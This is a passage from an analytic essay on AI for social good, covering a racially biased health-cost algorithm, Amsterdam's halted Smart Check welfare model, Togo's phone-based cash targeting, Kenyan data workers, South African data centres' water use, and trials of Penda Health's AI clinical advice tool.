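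Hospitals used the system to fill places on programmes that give very sick patients dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and hospitals referred those between the 55th and 97th to their own doctors for a decision. The developers wanted to find people with complex health needs, but the system predicted the cost of each patient's care. This seems reasonable, since sick people's care generally costs more and insurers already have the billing records.

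American health care spends less on a Black patient than on an equally sick White one. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* lists some of the reasons the researchers suggested: Black patients are more likely to have low incomes, and poorer patients, even with insurance, use medical services less because of time and distance. The researchers used data from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. Black patients had an average of 1.90 active chronic illnesses and cost $8,442 a year, while White patients had 1.20 and cost $7,540. A crude division gives about $4,400 per illness for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients. The system used spending as a measure of health, so it treated patients with lower spending as healthier. At the score for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses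 than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The developers designed the system to predict costs, which was the wrong target. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this problem, because the system predicted costs about equally well for both groups.

This case is encouraging for reformers because the fault was in a specific place, and correcting it would have sent nurses to many sick people the system had missed. Later work suggests that developers can also look for such faults early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a tool that compared three possible targets (total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions) and could identify the least biased using the records of only 1,024 patients.

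Critics can use the same figures. The developers chose cost because bills are easy to obtain, but the bills reflected years of unequal access to care, and so did the model's predictions. A better target would not change that access. It would also add no places to the programme, so every Black patient who gained one would displace a healthier White patient. Balch (2024), in *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust*, calls such work "algorithmic reformism", meaning that it redesigns an algorithm without questioning the problem it is supposed to solve or who has power over it, and judges such reform largely unsuccessful. That seems too harsh for this case. A rise from 17.7% to 46.5% would matter a great deal to the patients concerned, even though the hospitals would still have to ration care and Black patients would still find it harder to see a doctor.

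Neither side makes much of a further gap, between how sick patients are and how much extra care would help them. The hospitals assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most. Obermeyer and colleagues note that finding out who would benefit is a different and harder problem, because it requires estimating how much the care would help each patient. Some very sick people may be beyond the programme's help, while others who are less ill might avoid a crisis with a few phone calls, so even a perfect measure of illness could lead the programme to choose the wrong patients.

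### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid biased targets and careless testing when it began designing Smart Check in 2019, a model to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The Netherlands had good reason to be careful, because the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. More than half of Amsterdam's own investigations of applicants found no wrongdoing, and an investigation could delay badly needed money. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the faulty applications, save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

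Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, describes the precautions Amsterdam took. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier claims, but not gender, nationality, age or proxies for them such as postcodes. The city consulted its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, tested the model for bias and listed it in the public Dutch Algorithm Register.

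The city also consulted the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included welfare recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to drop age and several other variables, but it objected to the project itself. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop, and that scoring everybody was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, although by Bondi and colleagues' standard the council's objection would have meant that Smart Check was not for social good.

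Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation worthy". Its training data therefore reflected the judgement of the officials it was supposed to improve on. In the first tests it wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one.

Fairness turned out to depend on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows that the first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, which looks like bias against foreigners. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch, which looks like bias against the Dutch. When groups differ in how often their applications need a check, closing one of these gaps will open another. The city wanted to spread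 the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the first measure by giving some past cases more weight in training than others. The gap between nationalities nearly closed, but the gap between full-time parents, who were already wrongly flagged more often, and other applicants grew.

In the summer of 2023 the city ran the corrected model on almost 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that needed a check. Bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. In November the official in charge of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

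The model flagged too many applicants because more than half of its training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applicants in practice. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the score at which the model flagged someone. The reversal of the bias is more troubling because nobody has explained it. Members of the team wanted another year to work on it, and one failed pilot doesn't prove that they would have failed again.

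The city measured the harm, published it and stopped the model, so defenders of careful AI can fairly say that the safeguards worked. But the city then went back to its caseworkers, who by its own analysis wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on those biases. Stopping the model left applicants with a process that was also unfair and that nobody was correcting.

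Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always maintained this. She and other advocates wanted the city to address benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and the distrust recipients faced. No version of Smart Check could have addressed either problem, because the model was designed to identify whom to suspect. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. That algorithm would also make predictions about individuals and need similar data, but the people it correctly flagged would receive money.

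### When there is not enough to go round

Togo's government used prediction in roughly the way de Zwart had in mind. More than half of Togo's people lived below the international poverty line when the Covid-19 pandemic began, and lockdowns threatened their incomes and food. The government launched an emergency cash programme called Novissi, but it could not pay everyone in need and had no comprehensive register showing who was poorest. Critics of prediction need to explain how such a government should choose whom to pay, because it would still have to choose even if it didn't score people.

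Emily Aiken, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues helped the programme choose whom to pay, and published an evaluation in 2022. *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data*, from J-PAL, a research network that tests anti-poverty programmes, summarises that evaluation. They surveyed a sample of people about their living standards, then trained a model to recognise the patterns of phone use that went with poverty. They applied the model to the records of other mobile subscribers and gave priority to those it scored as poorest. The programme paid out millions of dollars in this way.

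The evaluation compared the phone scores with other ways of choosing recipients, chiefly by their exclusion errors, meaning poor people whom a method leaves out. Compared with the geographic options that the government was considering, such as paying people in the poorest areas, the phone scores reduced exclusion errors by 4–21%. Where a geographic method left out 100 poor people, the phone scores would have left out between 79 and 96. Compared with methods that rely on a full social register, which Togo did not have, the phone scores increased exclusion errors by 9–35%.

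A universal payment would have no exclusion errors if everyone could collect it, but each recipient would get less. In a population of 1,000 people, 300 of them poor, a budget of $30,000 would give everyone $30, and the poor would receive $9,000 between them. If a model picked 300 people to pay and half of them were poor, 150 poor people would get $100 each. The poor as a group would then receive $15,000, but the other 150 poor people would get nothing. Which is better depends on whether $30 is enough to keep a family fed, and on how much worse it is to leave some people with nothing than to give everyone too little. A more accurate model would strengthen the case for targeting but wouldn't settle the question. Paying people through their phones would miss anyone without a phone, whether or not the payment was universal.

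Like Salta's system, Novissi did not address the structural causes of the problem it targeted. Phone records don't explain why half a country is poor, and the payments were not meant to change that. But the prediction target was close to what people cared about, officials had decided on the help before they scored anyone, and a mistaken payment cost the government some money without exposing the recipient to an investigation. The people it missed had the stronger complaint, because a poor woman whose phone use resembled a richer woman's got nothing and could hardly have guessed why.

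Critics can still ask why there was so little money and why Togo had no register. Both resulted from earlier decisions by Togo's governments and others. That is a good reason to build a register and argue for a larger budget, but a government could not wait for either during a lockdown. The argument from scarcity is much weaker in ordinary times. In Amsterdam, the only scarce resource Smart Check would have allocated was investigators' time, and Salta could have taught every pupil about contraception without identifying individual pupils.

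## Who supplies the data, labour and materials, and who profits

Researchers needed phone records, survey answers and computers before Togo could score its mobile subscribers. Every AI programme needs similar inputs. Some people provide data and others label it, and the machines use minerals, electricity and water that someone else might have wanted. Critics call this extraction when the people who provide the inputs get little of the value and have little say. The reproduction claim applies to these people too, however well the programme treats its beneficiaries.

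### What companies gain from their own projects

Magalhães and Couldry studied what technology companies take from the projects they give away. Five of their 18 cases came from Google, four each from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, and one from Amazon. They found no suitable project at Apple. They gathered web pages, legal filings and earlier research, and searched for patent applications under the names of the staff involved. They concluded that the companies treat social good as datafied, probabilistic and profitable.

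Magalhães and Couldry use "datafied" to mean that the companies assume more good requires more data. Google's report on its 2018 competition described the shortage of data on vulnerable people as a barrier, and suggested that funders and policymakers use their influence to support collecting more. The report mentioned privacy and security risks, but Magalhães and Couldry object that it set no limits on monitoring and left technologists to decide what counted as harmful.

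Magalhães and Couldry's main example of "probabilistic" good is Facebook's suicide prevention tool. The software estimates how likely a post is to signal self-harm and sends posts above a threshold to human reviewers, who can show the user a helpline number. Lowering the threshold catches more people at risk but overwhelms the reviewers with harmless posts. Facebook's staff discussed this trade-off openly, and the company hired more reviewers. Magalhães and Couldry grant that many users probably benefited, but they object that the company accepted in advance that it would miss some people, when it might have saved more lives by paying for local helplines. The comparison with helplines is the stronger part of this objection, though they don't test it. Helplines also miss everyone who doesn't call, so the tool's misses count against it only if the alternative would have missed fewer people.

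They found several routes to profit:

- Facebook's donation button collects card details and transaction histories, which its privacy policy lets the company use for its own business interests.
- Amazon held a competition for apps with a positive impact on the world, but people could use the winning apps only through Alexa, its voice assistant.
- IBM advertised nine pending patents that had come out of its social-good work.
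- New Mexico's attorney general alleged in a 2020 lawsuit that Google had used its free school software to collect children's data and had mined their email for advertising. Google called the claims factually wrong.

Magalhães and Couldry warn that they relied on what companies chose to publish and could not confirm its accuracy. This matters less for a study of how companies think about social good than it would for a study of what the projects achieved. Their choice of cases matters more, because they looked for projects that used data about vulnerable people and set aside conventional donations, which made it likely that the projects would be datafied. The finding about profit is more informative because the selection didn't guarantee it. Still, a pending patent or a permissive privacy policy shows only that a company could make money from a project, not how much it made or whether the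 users gave up more than they got.

### Data colonialism

Magalhães and Couldry explain their findings through data colonialism, a thesis Couldry developed with Ulises Mejias. In IT for Change's interview *Data colonialism brings about a new social order* (2022), Couldry and Mejias argue that companies now take data from everyday life, including friendships, schooling, farm work and health, much as European empires took land and its resources. Mejias also sees a continuity in the excuses. Colonisers treated nature, and then the labour of the people they conquered, as cheap and there for the taking. Companies now describe data as exhaust that people give off anyway, which only firms with advanced technology can turn into something that benefits everyone. Social-good projects fit this pattern well, since empires also claimed to be improving the people they ruled.

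The obvious objection to comparing data collection with colonialism is that colonialism killed people on an enormous scale. Mejias raises it himself, and says that adults and children in the Spanish mines in Mexico had a life expectancy of four years. He replies that the violence continues in physical and symbolic forms, and gives the example of a person who is denied health care because of an algorithm. That person may suffer or die, and few critics of the comparison would deny that data systems can do such grave harm. But the example does not show that collecting data resembles running those mines.

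Data also differ from silver because a company can copy them without depriving anyone of the original. A farmer who lets an app record her field still has the field and everything she knows about it. In Couldry's account, though, precision agriculture makes her own knowledge seem worthless beside the machine's and leaves her little chance to add to the machine's. This is a real loss of standing and control, but it depends on how people use the data, not on the recording alone.

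The breadth of the thesis is another difficulty. Couldry and Mejias apply it to rich countries as much as poor ones, and they count companies in China, India and Africa among those doing the extracting. An office worker in London who accepts personalised advertisements and a villager who must have an eye scan to get food aid are both subjects of data colonialism, though the villager can hardly refuse. Couldry and Mejias say they are not making a one-to-one comparison with historical colonialism, but that both systems serve to extract resources. That answers the charge of exaggeration, but it leaves the term less useful for deciding who has the stronger grievance.

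Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, who is working with the African Union on an AI strategy, gives a narrower version. In an interview in Democracy Now!'s *Colonial AI* (2026), he described colonialism as control of resources, knowledge and the terms of exchange, and said all three kinds of control are visible in African AI. His version is easier to test on a particular project because an investigator can find out who holds the data, who interprets them and who sets the price.

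### Speech recordings from rural India

Speech software works poorly in many Indian languages because developers have few recordings to train it on. Microsoft's Project ELLORA pays rural workers to supply some. According to Hernández Jurado and Maitra, many of these workers have no smartphone or internet access and are therefore unlikely to benefit from the resulting software. Microsoft adds the recordings to its data and can make money from them as it sees fit.

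The workers were paid, so the complaint is about what happens afterwards. Part of it is a prediction about who will benefit. A woman without a smartphone might still gain if a clinic's telephone line or a government office could understand her language, and Hernández Jurado and Maitra offer no evidence on whether this has happened. The complaint about control is stronger, because once the company owns a recording, the speaker has no claim on earnings from it and no say in who uses it.

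Karya, a non-profit data company that grew out of Microsoft's research laboratory in India, tries to address this complaint through its contracts. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in 2023 that it paid workers about $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage, and passed on the proceeds whenever it resold the data they had made. These terms show that a buyer of speech data can afford to pay well and share later income, but not what ELLORA's own contributors received. A high hourly rate also does little for someone who gets only a few days' work, and royalties come only if the data is resold. Even then, speakers get money but no power to refuse a customer, which community-owned licences are meant to give them.

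Taking the work away from companies would not necessarily help. Hernández Jurado and Maitra also criticise BhashaDaan, an Indian government project that collects speech and text from the public. They argue that it appeals to people's pride in their mother tongues while serving a nationalist programme to make Hindi the unifying language, and that it draws attention away from how little the government spends on preserving other languages.

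### Data workers in Kenya

Developers also need people to label images, grade a model's answers and review violent or sexual material. Technology companies pass much of this work to outsourcing firms, and Kenya has become a centre for it because it has good internet access and many English speakers. The best-known dispute concerns moderators who reviewed posts for Facebook. Although that work was not part of a social-good programme, the same firms and workers also serve AI developers. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports that Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data in Kenya for eight years, has prompted the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A charity that builds a health adviser on a commercial model relies on work like his.

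Meta, Facebook's owner, announced its Nairobi content review centre in 2019 with the outsourcing firm Sama. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a recruit who had taught science to university students and who, within weeks, saw the faces of people he knew in the material he had to review. Workers told the Associated Press that they were paid 60,000 shillings ($414) a month to watch horrific content for eight hours a day, and accused Sama of doing little to provide counselling. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre records that both companies defended their practices.

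In January 2023 Sama dismissed more than 180 moderators, who then sued. That June a judge found no justification for the redundancies and ordered the companies to keep paying the moderators until the full hearing, according to Foxglove (2023), a British legal charity that supports them. Settlement talks failed in October, and in September 2024 an appeal court confirmed that Meta could be sued in Kenya. Further postponements followed, and one of the moderators, Naftali Wambalo, complained in allAfrica's *Kenya* that the delay was adding to the psychological harm. In April 2026 the labour court ruled in favour of 187 former moderators, according to a summary in Ground News' *Kenya* (2026).

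The dispute continued after the ruling. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, reports that in November the Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, was still calling for compensation, investigations and tighter rules on outsourcing. Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports that another 30 former moderators have sued for 3.6 billion shillings over trauma and exploitation.

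On 16 April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta had ended a major contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). During the layoffs WageIndicator, which collects pay data worldwide, surveyed Kenyan data workers with the help of the workers' own organisation, the Data Labelers Association. In the previous month, women had earned an average of about 21,850 shillings from their main employer or platform, and men about 26,100, or roughly $200. After adjusting for hours, WageIndicator found that 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. But only two in ten men and none of the women reached its "living tariff", an estimate of what self-employed people need to earn to live on after paying for their own internet, electricity and insurance. Women also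 spent an average of 20 unpaid hours a month on tasks such as training and looking for work.

Six in ten respondents found the work mentally exhausting, and nine in ten worried about their future. Only 57 people answered, all volunteers who had heard about the survey during mass redundancies, so the percentages can't be generalised to Kenya's data workers as a whole. The pay figures are still a useful correction to both employers and their critics. Most respondents earned more than a comparable minimum wage, but most still couldn't cover their costs.

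Individual testimony conveys the psychological harm better than the survey does. A former labeller named Asia, who had worked on AI sex bots, told 404 Media that he developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress and could no longer be intimate with his wife. He is now secretary general of the association, which is demanding better pay and mental health care and an end to strict non-disclosure agreements. Moderators have also described software that scores their speed and accuracy. According to testimony in AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators*, they could lose money for missing a target even when the material was complex and unclear. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford research project that assesses working conditions, reports that Sama and similar firms have also been accused of forced labour and human trafficking. Testimony and allegations can't establish how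 common these harms are, and non-disclosure agreements make it harder to find out.

The workers have had some success organising. The Data Labelers Association gained 339 members in its first week, according to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, and had 1,100 by June 2026. It has been working with Kenyan ministries to draft a code of conduct for employers. One large firm, CloudFactory, now offers three- and six-month contracts on new projects. A Kenyan court has also ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements, according to Omelo and Nyarianya's *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*.

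These workers still have little bargaining power. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 35 technology workers petitioned against a bill on outsourcing. They said that Kenya's president had promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits, and that companies had threatened to withdraw their investments unless the bill passed. Whatever Meta's reasons for leaving, the layoffs showed that a client can end a thousand jobs by ending one contract. This is close to what Young meant by structural injustice. Kenya wants investment, Sama has to win contracts, and Meta can buy the same work elsewhere. If only one of them raised its standards, it might lose business to a competitor. But Muthoni also reports that one employee accuses Meta and Sama of abuse and intimidation. If true, those would be ordinary wrongs, for which a court could hold the companies responsible.

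Joan Kinyua, the association's president, told WageIndicator that people who work directly for Meta tend to be well paid, but that wages are very low when the company outsources the work. The industry's larger profits go to the companies that own the models, cloud services and chips, and a few firms dominate each of these markets. A grant or free software for an African charity returns some of that money to Africa, but not to the labellers.

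### Electricity, water and minerals

Some of the sharpest recent disputes over AI's physical impact have been in South Africa. Its president, Cyril Ramaphosa, says the country has 70% of Africa's data-centre capacity (Magome and Gumede, 2026, *Civil rights groups call to halt South Africa's data center boom*). The fullest case against the expansion is Foxglove's *Data Centres and Human Rights in South Africa* (2026), a joint submission with local campaigners to the country's Human Rights Commission. It reports more than 60 data centres with a disclosed capacity of about 500 megawatts. New "hyperscale" sites, the very large kind that cloud companies use, would add about 1,200 megawatts. One planned in Durban would use 400 megawatts, equal to a quarter of the city's total electricity demand.

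In April 2026 Foxglove and Housing Assembly, a movement of people in informal settlements and poor housing, objected to a data centre that the American company Equinix wanted to build in Cape Town. The city nearly ran out of water in 2018, and some people living across the road from the site share taps that work only intermittently. The application included almost no information about how much water or electricity the centre would use. The planning tribunal approved it in July. One member dissented, saying, "I do not have enough information to make an important decision such as this." The objectors have appealed.

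Equinix had not given a figure for water use, so Foxglove estimated one. Conventional cooling evaporates about 25.5 million litres of water a year for each megawatt of capacity. At about 174 megawatts, Equinix's proposed Cape Town facilities would consume more than 4.4 billion litres a year, as much as 18,000 South African households. The estimate holds only if the centres use evaporative cooling and run near full capacity. Operators increasingly describe their cooling as closed-loop, which means it recirculates the same water, though such systems can need more electricity.

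The Internet Service Providers' Association, whose members include data-centre operators, says that local centres use much less water than the global average and have caused neither power shortages nor higher tariffs. In November it told the commission that the fears were overblown and that much of the evidence came from the United States (van Rooyen, 2026, *Data centre fears are overblown and imported, says Ispa*). Its objection to the evidence has some merit, since Foxglove also draws on American studies and general rates of water use. But the operators have the local figures and could settle the argument by publishing them. Eskom, the state electricity company, refused to tell journalists how much power existing centres use, citing a privacy law (GroundUp, *South Africa needs data centres, but not without transparency*).

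Operators also point out that Eskom now has more electricity than it can sell. An article in the Daily Maverick (2026) counters that the surplus comes from coal, and that selling it to data centres would sustain demand for coal just when the country has promised to reduce it. The article argues that because the public paid for that electricity, the public should decide openly whether it goes to factories, households or data centres. A housing campaigner raised a similar concern about land in a statement published by Foxglove, saying that people whom apartheid had pushed to the outskirts were still waiting for well-located land that was now going to data centres.

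Unions and community groups took up all these issues at an "alternative AI Indaba", or gathering, in Johannesburg on 16 and 17 November 2026. In an open letter, Daily Maverick's *Dear Mr President, the alternative AI Indaba wants a word* (2026), they listed questions about decent work, natural resources, and access to water and electricity for Ramaphosa to answer himself and to put to technology companies during his visit to Silicon Valley. They also reminded him that organised labour had joined his previous delegation to the United States. On the day the letter appeared, TechCentral's *Ramaphosa pitches ageing power stations as AI data centre sites* (2026) reported that he was offering ageing power stations to American companies as data centre sites. Neither side is demanding that South Africa do without data centres. In its submission, Foxglove asks the government to consider a pause on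 new hyperscale centres until it has held an inquiry and set rules, including compulsory disclosure for each site.

Hernández Jurado and Maitra note that Africa is among the largest suppliers of the critical minerals that AI hardware needs, and also holds a significant amount of electronic waste. They say these burdens fall disproportionately on women. But minerals are harder to trace than water, because refiners mix metal from many mines, and makers of cars, phones and power lines buy the same minerals. A community near a mine may have a serious complaint against the mining company, but it may be impossible to tell how much of the metal ended up in a computer that runs AI.

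### How much of this harm does one small project cause?

A project that advises pregnant women or identifies diseased crops uses only a tiny part of this industry. One measure of its harm is its average share, which is the industry's total harm multiplied by the project's fraction of total use. Another is its added harm, which is how much more harm occurs with the project than would occur without it.

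If a health charity's tool answered two million questions a year, at one watt-hour each, it would use 2,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. At Foxglove's rate for evaporative cooling, that would take about 5,800 litres of water, roughly what a South African household uses in nine days. A 100-megawatt data centre running at full power for a year uses about 438,000 times as much electricity. Even if each answer took ten times as much electricity as assumed, the tool's direct use of electricity and water would be very small next to a benefit such as preventing a few deaths.

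For this electricity and water, the average share and the added harm are about the same, because each question makes the servers do extra work. They differ for work that people have already finished. If the tool accounted for one-millionth of a model's use, its average share would include one-millionth of the harm to the people who labelled the training data. Its added harm from that labelling would be zero, because the work and the trauma it caused came before the charity signed up.

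New buildings fall somewhere in between. A charity's demand can still help lead an operator to build a data centre, even though no operator will build one for a single charity. Suppose an operator adds 100 megawatts of capacity whenever demand grows by that much. It would expand once for every 438,000 customers of this size, and one of them would trigger the expansion. Nobody knows which one, so each has about a 1 in 438,000 chance of causing all of it. Each customer's expected contribution is therefore about 1/438,000 of the expansion, the same as its average share. The charity adds less if the operator has plenty of spare capacity, or plans around a few giant customers and ignores the small ones.

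Some projects add more than their average share of harm. If a farming charity hires people to label 50,000 photographs of diseased leaves, it causes whatever harm that work does, because nobody would have done it otherwise. The charity also sets the wage and hours, so it can prevent most of the harm. A project could also add harm through its reputation. If a minister won approval for a 160-megawatt data centre by citing a small maternal health service, that approval would matter far more than the few thousand litres of water the service used. Ramaphosa has linked data centres to better digital public services, but there is no evidence that a particular charitable project has influenced such a decision.

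Critics have good reasons for refusing to judge AI use only by the harm it adds. That measure takes the existing industry for granted, so every user can say that the labellers have already suffered. But the labellers suffered making a product that all these users wanted, and developers will commission more labelling for the next version because they expect such users to return. Small amounts also add up. Hernández Jurado and Maitra invoke the Jevons paradox, the historical pattern in which more efficient machines led people to use so much more of a resource that the savings disappeared. If each answer takes half the electricity but people ask three times as many questions, every project can report an improvement while total consumption rises by half.

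Magalhães and Couldry go further, arguing that what matters is not whether such projects "are done well or badly" but "that they are done at all", because each one opens another part of life to data collection and makes governments more dependent on the companies that do it. Comparing only water use and wages would miss this loss of power. But counting every project as equally harmful ignores the difference between a leaf-disease app that stores its pictures on the farmer's phone and a service that sends a whole district's medical records to a foreign company. The service creates far more dependence.

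The two measures suit different decisions. A charity deciding whether to switch its tool on needs to know the added harm, because that is all it could prevent by leaving the tool off. The average share is more useful for setting how much each user should pay towards compensating labellers or repairing a water supply, though who owes that money is a separate moral question. A planning tribunal needs the total for the whole site. The Cape Town tribunal did not have that figure, and without it nobody can work out a small project's share.

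## Whether AI advice in primary care makes patients better

The water and electricity that a small health project uses would matter little if the project made sick people better. Defenders of AI for social good expect many projects to do this, mainly because doctors are scarce where the need is greatest. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomised trial in Kenya. Patients in Kenya and many other countries therefore often see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and may have no senior colleague to ask about a difficult case. If software could give that officer a competent second opinion for a few cents, it would seem wrong to withhold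 it until the country had trained enough doctors.

The argument for AI tools that advise clinicians is about the quality of care, because the patient has already reached a clinic, though defenders usually present it as an argument about access. (Tuberculosis screening comes closer to improving access, since software can read X-rays where there is no radiologist.) The argument is no weaker for being about quality. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system.

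### The steps between advice and recovery

AI advice can make a patient better only if it is right and the officer notices it and changes the decision. The clinic then needs the right test and medicine, and the patient has to be able to pay for them and use them. Finally, the treatment has to help more than time alone would, which is far from certain in primary care, where many patients have colds and stomach upsets that pass.

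Suppose 1,000 people visit a clinic and its officers would choose the wrong treatment for 200 of them. An AI tool flags 150 of these mistakes, the officers correct 75, and 60 of those patients get the right medicine. If 50 of the 60 would have recovered anyway, ten people benefit. Researchers who read the clinic's notes would see errors fall by more than a third, from 200 to 125, but if they telephoned the patients, they would be looking for a difference of ten in 1,000.

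The first researcher uses a process measure, which records what staff do, such as making a correct diagnosis. The second uses an outcome measure, which records what happens to patients, such as recovery. Studies that use process measures need fewer patients because mistakes are much more common than deaths. Process measures are good evidence of benefit only if the later steps in care also work.

### Fewer errors in the notes

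Most of the evidence comes from Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, mostly in low- and middle-income neighbourhoods. Its tool, AI Consult, runs on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. In the first version, which Penda introduced in February 2024, officers clicked a button to get advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which officers had requested advice. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of these visits. In 3.4%, the model made something up or misread the notes. For instance, it took "FGC", an officer's shorthand for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision.

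More troublingly, the officers changed nothing in 62% of the visits, and their final notes fully or partly reflected 58% of the potentially harmful advice, compared with 22% of the beneficial advice. The panel judged 7.8% of the responses potentially harmful. At least some of the gap can be explained by the kind of errors the AI made. When the researchers reviewed the cases they had classed as major safety concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as the AI failing to challenge a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer can "follow" that kind of advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually means reconsidering a decision. Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

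In January 2025 Penda redesigned the tool so that the model checks the notes in the background. A green signal means it has found no problem, and a yellow one offers advice that the officer can open or ignore. A red one shows a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied this version over 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics. Penda had randomly assigned 57 clinicians to use the tool and 49 to work without it. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing whether the clinician had the tool. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

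OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians on the panel and took part in the analysis, and 17 of the 18 authors worked for either OpenAI or Penda. These are strong interests, but the random assignment and blinded ratings limited how much they could bias the results. The authors also published a result that did not support their case. In follow-up calls about a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. Chance could easily explain the difference, and only about 39% of patients answered the call.

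A more serious weakness is that the panel saw only the notes. AI Consult encourages officers to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. If an officer listens to a child's chest but doesn't record it, a reviewer will assume it never happened. Prompting the officer to record it makes the care look better without changing it. Some of the 16% and 13% improvements may come from fuller notes, and the study cannot show how much.

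Patients' own reports are also an imperfect guide. Patients given medicines that the panel judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere than patients given only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they feel they need. When an officer correctly refuses an antibiotic, the patient may go to another clinic.

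Okumu (2026), a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital, recalls in *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* that *Time* magazine reported the results and that they felt like a turning point for the field. Okumu hopes that AI can help African clinics but warns against "premature celebration".

### The randomised trial

Agweyu and colleagues' trial tested the redesigned tool at all 16 clinics, enrolling 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They were treated by 103 clinical officers, 52 with AI Consult and 51 without it. Callers telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and six Kenyan family physicians decided whether the treatment had failed. Neither the callers nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in. Treatment failure, the main measure, meant that the patient had come back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher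 level, or suffered a safety event, which could be anything from a missed diagnosis or inappropriate prescription to death. The measure therefore covered mostly patient outcomes, but also some of the care process.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjusting for clinic and officer, the researchers calculated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The odds are the number of patients for whom treatment failed divided by the number for whom it did not. The data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in these odds to an 8% increase, including no effect.

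The raw percentages slightly favour working without AI, while the adjusted ratio favours the tool. The likeliest reason is that the researchers randomised officers, not patients, and the two groups of officers were spread unevenly over the clinics. At Kawangware, officers with the tool saw 329 of the trial's patients and officers without it saw 24. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics because their patients are sicker, the group that sees more patients there will look worse whatever the tool does. Invented figures for two clinics show how this can reverse a result:

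| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 30 failures in 1,000 (3%) | 16 failures in 400 (4%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 3 failures in 400 (0.75%) | 10 failures in 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 failures in 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 failures in 1,400 (1.9%) |

The failure rate is a quarter lower with AI at each clinic. It is higher with AI overall because most of the AI patients went to clinic A, where failures are more common. An adjusted analysis in effect compares patients within the same clinic. The trial's analysis also allowed for differences between officers, so one officer with many failures could not dominate the result.

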